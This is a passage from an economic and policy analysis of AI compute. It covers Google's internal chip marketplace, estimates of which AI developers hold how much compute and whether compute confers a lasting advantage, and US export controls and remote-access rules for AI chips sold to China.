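If the result is positive, the price gets more of the scarce good to those who need it most than equal rations would, and if it is negative, equal rations do better. The second term grows as the market-clearing price rises, so a severe shortage strengthens the case for rations.

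Buyers of AI chips differ widely in both need and funding. A frontier developer needs thousands of times as many chips as a small start-up, so giving every company the same number would not make sense. Among start-ups of similar size, though, needs may differ less than funding does, and limiting each to the same number of chips could work better than an auction. Weitzman was thinking of goods that households need, such as medical care, but companies' budgets are a better guide to need than household incomes are, because investors try to give more money to companies that will use it well.

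### Google's Quota Marketplace

Google runs a market of this kind for its own teams. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how the market allocates several hundred thousand accelerators for training. It covers every business unit and a double-digit percentage of Google's accelerators.

Google used to divide its AI chips into a fixed pool for each business unit and review the division every quarter or half-year. Managers had to predict each team's needs months ahead, and units often could not use each other's idle chips.

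#### Budgets

Teams in the new system bid with credits, an internal currency:

1. Google's central administrators give each business unit a market weight, which sets its total purchasing power. The unit pays for this with real money from its budget.
2. The unit's managers issue credits to their teams at a steady rate.
3. The system values each credit at the unit's market weight divided by the number of credits it issues per hour.

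If a unit has a weight of 1,000 and issues 10,000 credits an hour, each credit is worth 0.1. If its managers double the number of credits, each is worth half as much. The managers can therefore shift purchasing power between their own teams, but they cannot increase the unit's total.

Teams can spend credits on any type of chip in any location, so central administrators don't have to decide which team gets which chip generation. Each team can choose between a few chips of a popular type and more chips of a cheaper one.

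#### Prices

About once a minute, the system sets a separate price for each type of chip. It chooses the price at which teams can afford exactly the number of chips available. Each team receives:

*chips = the smaller of (chips needed) and (bid ÷ price)*

Suppose 100 chips are available. Team A needs 80 and bids 60 credits, team B needs 50 and bids 40, and team C needs 10 and bids 20. At a price of 1.11 credits per chip, team A gets 54 chips, team B gets 36 and team C gets 10. Team C pays about 11 of the 20 credits it bid. If there were enough chips for everyone, the price would be zero.

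Some business units also own chips that they bought earlier. These units charge their teams the average price across all their chips, counting the ones they own as free. A unit that owns 30 chips and takes another 70 from the market at 1 credit each would charge its teams 0.7 credits per chip.

Software works down each team's list of jobs and calculates a bid, so engineers don't have to bid by hand. A team can set a maximum price for any job. To keep prices steady, the system accepts only bids that the team could sustain for two hours.

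#### What the theory guarantees

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Sivan and colleagues prove that their market achieves this under certain assumptions, and that a simpler system, which gives each team a fixed allowance of chip-hours to use when it likes, does not.

In one example, two teams share two chips over two rounds. The first team's work is worth 1 per chip in the first round and almost nothing in the second, and the reverse is true for the second team. If both teams ask for chips in both rounds, an allowance system splits the chips evenly, and each team gets a total value of about 1. In a market, each team spends its credits in the round when its work is worth more, gets both chips, and ends up with a value of 2.

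Suppose another allocation made one team better off than the market's allocation does, and no team worse off. At market prices, that team's new chips must cost more than its old ones, since otherwise it would already have bought them. The other teams' new chips must cost at least as much as their old ones, so the new allocation costs more in total. But both allocations contain the same chips and so must cost the same, which means no such allocation exists.

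The market also guarantees each team a minimum share over time. A team that pays on average *f* times the overall average price receives at least *1/f* of the share its budget entitles it to. For example, a team that often needs chips at busy times and pays 25% more than average gets at least 80% of its share.

These proofs assume that no team is large enough to affect prices, that teams can predict their needs and future prices, and that demand never falls below supply. They also cover only one type of chip. Even if all of this were true, the market would allocate chips well only if managers set budgets well. If they gave a poor project too many credits, it could buy more chips than it should have.

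#### What Google measured

Sivan and colleagues compared the market with one of Google's conventional pools. Each had hundreds of thousands of chips, and the comparison covers the same popular chip type in both. Some jobs in each pool ran opportunistically, on whatever chips were free and regardless of Google's priorities. The last row subtracts these jobs from the total.

| Share of chips | Quota Marketplace | Conventional pool |
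|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
| In use opportunistically | 5.67% | 33.5% |
| In use for prioritised work | about 87% | about 42% |

For every 100,000 chips, the market kept about 18,000 more in use and put more than twice as many on work that Google had prioritised.

The market also gets extra capacity from chips that Google isn't yet using for their intended purpose. Google holds some chips in reserve for surges in customer traffic, and new chips often arrive weeks before the unit that ordered them is due to receive them. Google can lend these chips to the market because the market can return them within minutes. Over a ten-week period, they increased the market's capacity by at least 25% at all times.

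Prices influenced which chips teams used. When Google introduced a new type that could partly replace an existing one, it was very cheap at first because teams had to adapt their software to use it. Teams heard about the low price from colleagues and moved their work, until the new type cost almost as much as the old one. Engineers will therefore adapt their software to a different chip if the saving is large enough, at least inside a company where both types run much of the same software.

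The system interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed pools do, so Google uses it for training, not for answering customers' requests. In about 10% of cases, a team that had won enough chips faced a shortage in the location where its job had to run.

These results are strong evidence that the market reduced idle time, but weaker evidence that it increased the value of Google's work. Google employees built the system and chose the comparison. Sivan and colleagues do not report assigning teams to the two pools at random, so teams with flexible work may have been more likely to use the market. A chip also counts as in use regardless of how valuable its job is.

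### Allocation by managers at OpenAI and Nvidia

Other AI companies seem to rely more on managers' judgement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called allocating GPUs there "pain and suffering" (Goldman 2026, *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*).

Goldman also interviewed Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep-learning research at Nvidia. His researchers' main complaint is that they want more GPUs, and he says one of his main jobs is trying to get them. Huang sometimes tells him the chips "are sold". Nvidia therefore puts at least some customers' orders ahead of its own research, which makes commercial sense because it earns about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales.

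Catanzaro's group received more resources as colleagues came to appreciate Nemotron, its family of freely available models. He credits this partly to better "storytelling". A manager who hears a good case can recognise a project's long-term value, which a team with few credits could not express in a bid. But allocating chips this way also rewards teams for being persuasive and takes up senior people's time.

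In Google's market, teams still have to lobby managers for credits, but the manager's decision is simpler because they can raise one team's budget without choosing which team must give up its chips. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has published figures on idle chips that could be compared with Google's.

### Why rival companies may not be able to copy it

Senior managers can settle disagreements between Google's teams about what matters, but nobody has that authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A market among those companies would have to use real money, so the ones with more funding would start with more purchasing power.

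Rival companies would also have more reason to cheat. Sivan and colleagues describe how a team could submit a huge job that is unlikely ever to start. Its bid would raise the price for everyone else, but the team would pay nothing, because Google charges only for chips that a job uses. Google's policies forbid this kind of deliberate disruption. A market between companies would probably have to charge bidders for the chips they won, even if the chips went unused.

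A more basic problem is that competitors can gain from one another's shortages. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia's customers saw each chip they received as an advantage for them and a disadvantage for rivals that went without. In the example of the three buyers, suppose that the developer could use another 20 chips, but would gain only $1 an hour from each. If keeping the start-up out of its market were worth another $12 per chip-hour, the developer would bid up to $13 and beat the start-up, which valued the chips at $12, even though the chips would then do almost no useful work.

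*Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models this problem with identical companies that first acquire capacity and then sell the same product. If capacity is scarce enough, they all end up with equal amounts. When total capacity exceeds a threshold, one company buys far more than the others and leaves part of it unused, which keeps the product's price high. An increase in supply that crosses the threshold can therefore reduce total output and harm customers.

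AI developers are not identical, and there is little sign that they are hoarding chips to weaken competitors. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term capacity because it needed more of it, and Amazon reportedly stored its racks while it waited for electricity. If the model applies to AI at all, hoarding is more likely once the shortage eases, when a rich developer could buy more chips than it needs and still leave its rivals short.

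## Estimates of who has the computing power, and whether it confers an advantage

Whether an AI developer could hoard chips, or win simply by having more of them, depends on how many of the world's chips each developer has. Developers don't publish their chip counts, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which distinguish the companies that own chips from those that use them.

### Owners and users

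Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese customers together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so ownership is a poor guide to what they can use. Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate of the chips in use by each of five frontier developers. "In use" means available to the developer, so some of the chips may be idle at any moment.

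| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Starting point of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
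| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Chip counts that SpaceX disclosed |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but buyers had not installed all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together therefore used between 22% and 30% of the world's working capacity. Including the laboratories at Google and Meta raises the share to 38% if installation takes one quarter and to nearly half if it takes two, though the longer delay would also reduce the number of working chips at Google and Meta.

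Much of the rest goes to work that has little to do with frontier models. Google and Meta run large systems that choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and other companies use chips for image generation, biology, robotics and smaller language models.

### How the OpenAI estimate works

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total power capacity year by year. Epoch AI converts the figure for the end of 2025 into chips in three steps:

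1. It starts from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed. It gives a 90% chance that this is the power of the computing equipment alone and a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads. After allowing for rounding and other errors, the median is 1,950 megawatts.
2. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia had sold between half a quarter and two quarters earlier.
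3. It divides the power for each type of chip by what one chip draws, and converts the chips into H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025 the mix was about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which works out at roughly 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

*1,950 × 945 ≈ 1.84 million*

The full model gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million, partly because it includes OpenAI's older A100s.

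Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it was running at about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 an hour, the typical one-year H100 rent that October, this would pay for:

*$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.64 million H100s*

Epoch AI's own version, which treats the price and the growth rate as uncertain, has the same median and a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

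Both methods start from figures about OpenAI that outsiders cannot audit. But one relies on watts per chip and the other on rent per hour, so an error in one conversion would not affect the other. The spending check also suggests that the gigawatts exclude cooling and other overheads. If they included them, the power estimate could be up to 30% lower and would fit the spending less well.

The assumption about the chip mix is weaker. OpenAI added about 1,300 megawatts in 2025. It would have ended the year with about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all of that had been Hopper, and almost 2 million if all of it had been Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI received the same mix as Nvidia's other customers, but OpenAI reportedly asked for Hopper in Phoenix when the Blackwell racks were late. If it did so at many sites, the true figure is nearer the bottom of the interval.

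What counts as OpenAI's computing power is also open to dispute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on capacity that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out, and including it could raise the total by up to about 25%.

### How much less certain the other estimates are

The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which said that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to understate a rival's capacity to investors, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. The other main assumption is that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of that power. Raising their share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.1 million.

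Anthropic probably got 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents from Amazon's Project Rainier sites in Indiana and Mississippi. It also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above a million is plausible. Its spending suggests a lower total. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo put its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

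For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies uncertain shares together. It estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

*3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million*

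The interval runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI or less than Anthropic.

These figures are for the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since narrowed the gap in spending. It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). If fourth-quarter spending only matches the third, the total for the year will be about $29 billion. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion.

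### The case that chips give a lasting lead

The usual argument is that more chips allow more experiments and larger models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more chips. This cycle would be stronger if AI systems did much of the research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to 吕, the threshold is one year of AI-driven progress equal to two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model reaches it.

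The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has always worked in an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company about to sell shares would prefer investors to think that a lack of chips limits its growth, since it is easier to buy chips than to find customers. But Anthropic's conduct fits the statement. It paid a premium for short-term capacity, expects to use more, and raised its customers' usage limits as soon as SpaceX's chips arrived. Google, meanwhile, tightened the limits on its own Gemini subscribers.

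### Revenue per dollar of compute

Tom's Hardware found in the October filing that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Since revenue from the same computing spending grew fivefold, a developer's income seems to depend on something besides its supply of chips.

Half-year figures show where the gain came from. The ratio is the share of compute used to serve customers multiplied by the revenue per dollar of that compute.

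| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | $1.14 | $6.84 |
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 |

Anthropic earned six times as much from each dollar of serving compute, while devoting a much larger share of its total compute to research, training and internal use. Some of the gain came from better software and newer chips, and some probably came from models that customers will pay more for and servers that sit idle less.

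Timing also pushed the ratio up. Anthropic attributes the rise to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its costs in early 2026 therefore depended on the demand it had expected in 2024 and 2025, and actual demand was far higher. In that case, the ratio would have risen even if Anthropic had not used its chips any better. The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy more capacity at short notice.

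Despite the trend, Anthropic earned less revenue than OpenAI for each dollar of computing in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, or about $0.80 for each dollar of cloud computing, according to figures that capefearadvisors takes from OpenAI's leaked accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion on $7.3 billion of computing, or $0.63 per dollar, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's ratio is also slightly inflated relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, while OpenAI in 2025 counted only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales.

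The stronger evidence that having more chips does not secure a lead comes from 2026. Anthropic entered the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and, based on Anthropic's reported spending, less than half of OpenAI's computing budget. But in April it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

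#### Why efficient developers still buy all they can

Anthropic has committed about $900 billion, nearly all of it to computing, and its higher revenue per dollar has not led it to buy less. This is to be expected if efficiency makes chips more valuable, because a developer that earns $2 from a dollar of compute has more reason to buy another dollar's worth than one that earns 40 cents.

Suppose one developer has computing power equal to 2 million H100s and another has 1 million, and a new method doubles the work that every chip can do. If only the smaller developer has the method, the two have equal effective computing power. If both adopt it, the larger developer's lead grows from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 2 million. An efficiency advantage therefore lasts only until rivals copy it, while a contract for chips lasts for years.

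Large orders are weak evidence that chips bring a lead, because they reflect what managers expect, and managers may also buy for fear of being left without. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of what extra compute earned. The company spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second quarter and took in $5.4 billion more revenue, or about $1.27 for each extra dollar spent. That is well below the second quarter's average of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute.

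Observers disagree about why. Anthropic points to the high price of short-term capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and similar products may be nearing saturation. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models had temporarily fallen behind in practical quality. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost another $600 million, but without them revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a little. If thezvi is right, extra chips are worth much less to a developer when customers prefer another developer's model.

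### Training, serving and entry

Chips could matter for making better models, for selling them, or for keeping new companies out. The evidence differs a lot between these.

#### Training better models

Developers use only part of their computing power to build their next model. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That split gives about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. Anthropic used at least 52% of its compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least 66% a year later. Those shares of its estimated fleet at the end of 2025 come to 620,000 to 790,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had almost 50% more computing power than Anthropic in total, but perhaps only 15% to 45% more for research. DeepMind's figure for research is probably also around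 a million, though that is little better than a guess.

These amounts are far larger than any training run whose size is public. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but used 32,000 to train Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth was the largest model Meta disclosed in 2025, and Meta never released it. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A larger fleet mainly lets researchers try more ideas, so its value depends on how good the ideas are. Meta had about as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

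Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly as many as Anthropic alone was using, yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI described DeepSeek's models as "not too far behind in quality".

Some of that closeness may depend on the leaders' chips. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. Followers would then save computing power only while others kept using theirs to build stronger models. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms, a group that probably includes laboratories training on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

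A follower that always stays a few months behind never overtakes the leader, but it takes part of the leader's profit because customers with simple tasks can use its cheaper model. Axios quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, as saying that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

#### Serving customers

Computing power gives a developer an almost direct advantage in serving customers, because each answer takes chip time. A developer with no spare chips has to turn customers away, slow its service or raise its prices.

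But developers partly choose how many chips are left for customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill on paying customers, and at least $5.9 billion on research, training and internal use. If it had moved a tenth of that $5.9 billion to customers, and earned its average of $6.84 in revenue per dollar of computing spent on them, it would have gained about $4 billion in revenue. The real gain would have been smaller, because the customers it was turning away were probably worth less than the ones it served. When Anthropic describes itself as short of compute, it means short after setting aside compute for research. It gave up a good deal of income to do this, which is decent evidence that its managers think research compute decides the company's future.

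Having more computing power to serve customers is an advantage only as long as the shortage lasts. A customer who hits a usage limit can switch to a rival the same day and come back when the limit rises.

#### Entry by smaller companies

Computing power matters most as a requirement for competing at all. xAI, founded in 2023, trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. At $2 an hour per chip, such a cluster costs about $350 million a year. At November 2026's price of $2.95, it would cost about $520 million, if a cloud company had that many chips to rent. Smaller clouds report queues, and a start-up without long-term contracts would join at the back.

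xAI also shows how little admission guarantees. By the end of 2024 it had about 203,000 H100-equivalents, against an estimated 209,000 for Anthropic. A year and a half later its parent company was renting a large part of its chips to Anthropic.

The barrier to entry may grow. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the rise in chip rental prices during early 2026. It also describes a scenario in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Everyone else's computing power would grow until shortly before the end of the fifth year, after which other users would have to give up chips unless production grew faster. The leaders' growth would also be limited, because a company that already uses most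 of the world's chips can't keep growing faster than the supply.

### Why these correlations do not establish cause

Successful developers can also buy more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the SpaceX, Google and Amazon deals followed within months. Data from the end of the year alone would show that the company had many chips and many customers, but not which came first. Investors add to the problem because they fund developers with strong researchers, who would produce better models on any given number of chips.

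The sample also has only five developers, which Epoch AI chose because it believes they have the most computing power, so comparing them cannot show what happens to a developer with very little. The intervals around their estimates overlap so much that the order of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic is uncertain. Epoch AI also estimated the computing power behind Google's business products partly from Google's third place in that market, so using the DeepMind estimate to test whether computing power brings market share would assume part of the answer.

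A better test would be a change in supply that had nothing to do with the developer's own success. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX doesn't meet that standard, because Anthropic sought it when demand was already surging. The capacity arrived within weeks and revenue grew by 144% in that quarter, but growth slowed to 47% in the next, when Anthropic had more chips than ever. American export rules come closer, since they restricted Chinese developers for reasons unrelated to how good their models were. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders under those rules, which counts against any strong version of the claim that computing power confers an advantage. Nobody has measured how far behind they would be without smuggled chips, rented capacity abroad and other developers' models to learn from.

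## Export controls and other rules on who may use the chips

American export rules on AI chips are the most ambitious attempt so far at compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for the idea. Chip makers and cloud companies also restrict who can use chips, sometimes under government pressure.

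### The case for governing AI through chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. A dataset or an algorithm can spread at almost no cost, and its original owner still has it. A chip can be in only one place, and a chip-hour that one developer uses is gone for everyone else. Sastry and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that chips have four useful properties:

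- They are detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- They are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- They are quantifiable, because regulators can count them and calculate their computing power.
- A few companies dominate their design and manufacture, so a government has to deal with only a few suppliers.

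Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence what developers build and when, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and limits on how many chips can work together. They disagreed among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that chip controls have weaknesses. Better algorithms allow developers to do more with the same chips, and some dangerous specialised models need little computing power. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, and can threaten privacy and concentrate power. The researchers therefore recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and controlling chips only where a risk justifies acting in advance.

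Events since 2024 support both the argument and the warnings. Tom's Hardware reported that a rack of Nvidia B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 internationally. A price gap that large means the controls keep many buyers out, and smugglers can make a lot of money by supplying the rest. Prosecutors have charged several senior employees of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China (Stan, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, 2026).

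### Which chips China can buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a chip maker could comply by slowing that connection. A year later BIS switched to performance density (computing power relative to chip size) and extended the controls to less powerful chips and more countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

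The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have had the US government allocate chips directly. It combined a worldwide licence requirement with limits on how many chips certain countries could receive, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

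Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to licence applications to sell older chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform, in trillions a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. For an H200 working in 8-bit arithmetic this gives:

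*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800*

The limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth both separate Hopper chips, such as the H200, from Blackwell chips, such as the GB200 and B300. A GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the H200's peak speed, so its TPP is almost 40,000. The H200 reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second and the B300 at 8,000.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the licence. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

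The relaxation has not brought many H200s into China. Beijing has withheld approval for large imports, and Tom's Hardware reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported that Nvidia said in November it was "no longer shipping" H200s.

Chinese customers have instead ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough for Nvidia to export. That is at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The card has less than a third of the B300's memory and lacks its fast links to other chips. Chinese-designed AI chips are an alternative, but Tom's Hardware puts their total supply in 2026 at no more than 3.5 million, against demand for well over 5 million.

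### Priority for American buyers

The January policy also gives American customers priority. An exporter seeking a licence must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times;
- making the chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users.

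If Nvidia had sold 800,000 H200s for use in the United States, for example, it could send at most 400,000 to China. The first condition is the hardest to meet in a shortage. H200s need parts that could go into Blackwell chips, so a literal reading might rule out almost any sale, but BIS could still approve one under the allowance for normal lead times.

The GAIN AI Act would have put a similar idea into law by requiring chip makers to offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version. President Trump has since added a financial disincentive to export, a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips intended for customers outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).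 Because BIS requires a US laboratory to test H200s before they go to China, chips made in Taiwan would probably incur the tariff on the way.

### Tencent's lease from Oracle

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. IFP estimated in October that such rentals could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

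The largest known example is Tencent's agreement to rent about 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times valued the five-year lease at about $7 billion, which works out at:

*$7 billion ÷ (100,000 × 43,800 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour*

Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, put the price 43% below standard H100 rents and noted that neither company had named the chips. The price suggests they are Hopper chips. At 690 H100s per megawatt, Oracle would earn about $9.7 million per megawatt each year, which matches the cheapest of CoreWeave's five-year contracts, but with GB200s it would earn only about $6.7 million. The low price could also mean that the $7 billion estimate is wrong or omits part of the payment.

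Oracle cancelled the lease about a month after the first reports, according to the Financial Times, which said US officials had raised concerns with Oracle. Reuters could not verify that account (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) reports that senior officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent to ask it to support Chinese chips. If these accounts are right, both governments disliked the deal, and Oracle gave up the revenue before BIS had published any explicit rule on renting chips.

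### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

At about the same time, five people told the Financial Times that Nvidia had instructed its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The limit applies only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it when the news agency AFP asked.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also more than halved its list of authorised Asian buyers and now requires providers in Southeast Asia that want to become official cloud partners to use its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. The shorter list pushed more Chinese companies towards renting chips, which the 51% instruction then made harder. Chinese companies have been the biggest customers of data centres in Southeast Asia, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was difficult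 to find enough other clients outside the United States.

Nvidia's 49% figure may come from its reading of the law. BIS has since stated that its existing rules already applied when a Chinese company was the buyer behind a purchase or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A partner that keeps its Chinese business to 49% stays below the one-half threshold.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

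BIS published a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. It applies to companies headquartered in China, Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main provisions work as follows:

1. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
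2. The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.
3. The control continues after the sale. A data centre that later starts renting out this much computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it has owned the chips for years.
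4. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Renting 750 H100s at November's rate would cost about $19 million a year. Tencent's 100,000 chips would have been at least 130 times the threshold. Nvidia's 49% limit would not have kept its partners below the threshold either. A Chinese customer using 49% of a data centre with 10,000 H100s would have 4,900 chips, more than six times the threshold.

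BIS adds together capacity in data centres that are linked and work as one. It also covers indirect use, such as a non-Chinese company training a model for a Chinese one. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could use the chips to answer customers' requests.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The rule on renting to Chinese companies has no such exemption, so Oracle would now need a licence for a deal like Tencent's.

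#### Doubts about the rule

The legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. WilmerHale points out that BIS went ahead without the change in the law it had apparently thought necessary. A court might therefore uphold the parts about shipping chips and reject the parts about renting them out.

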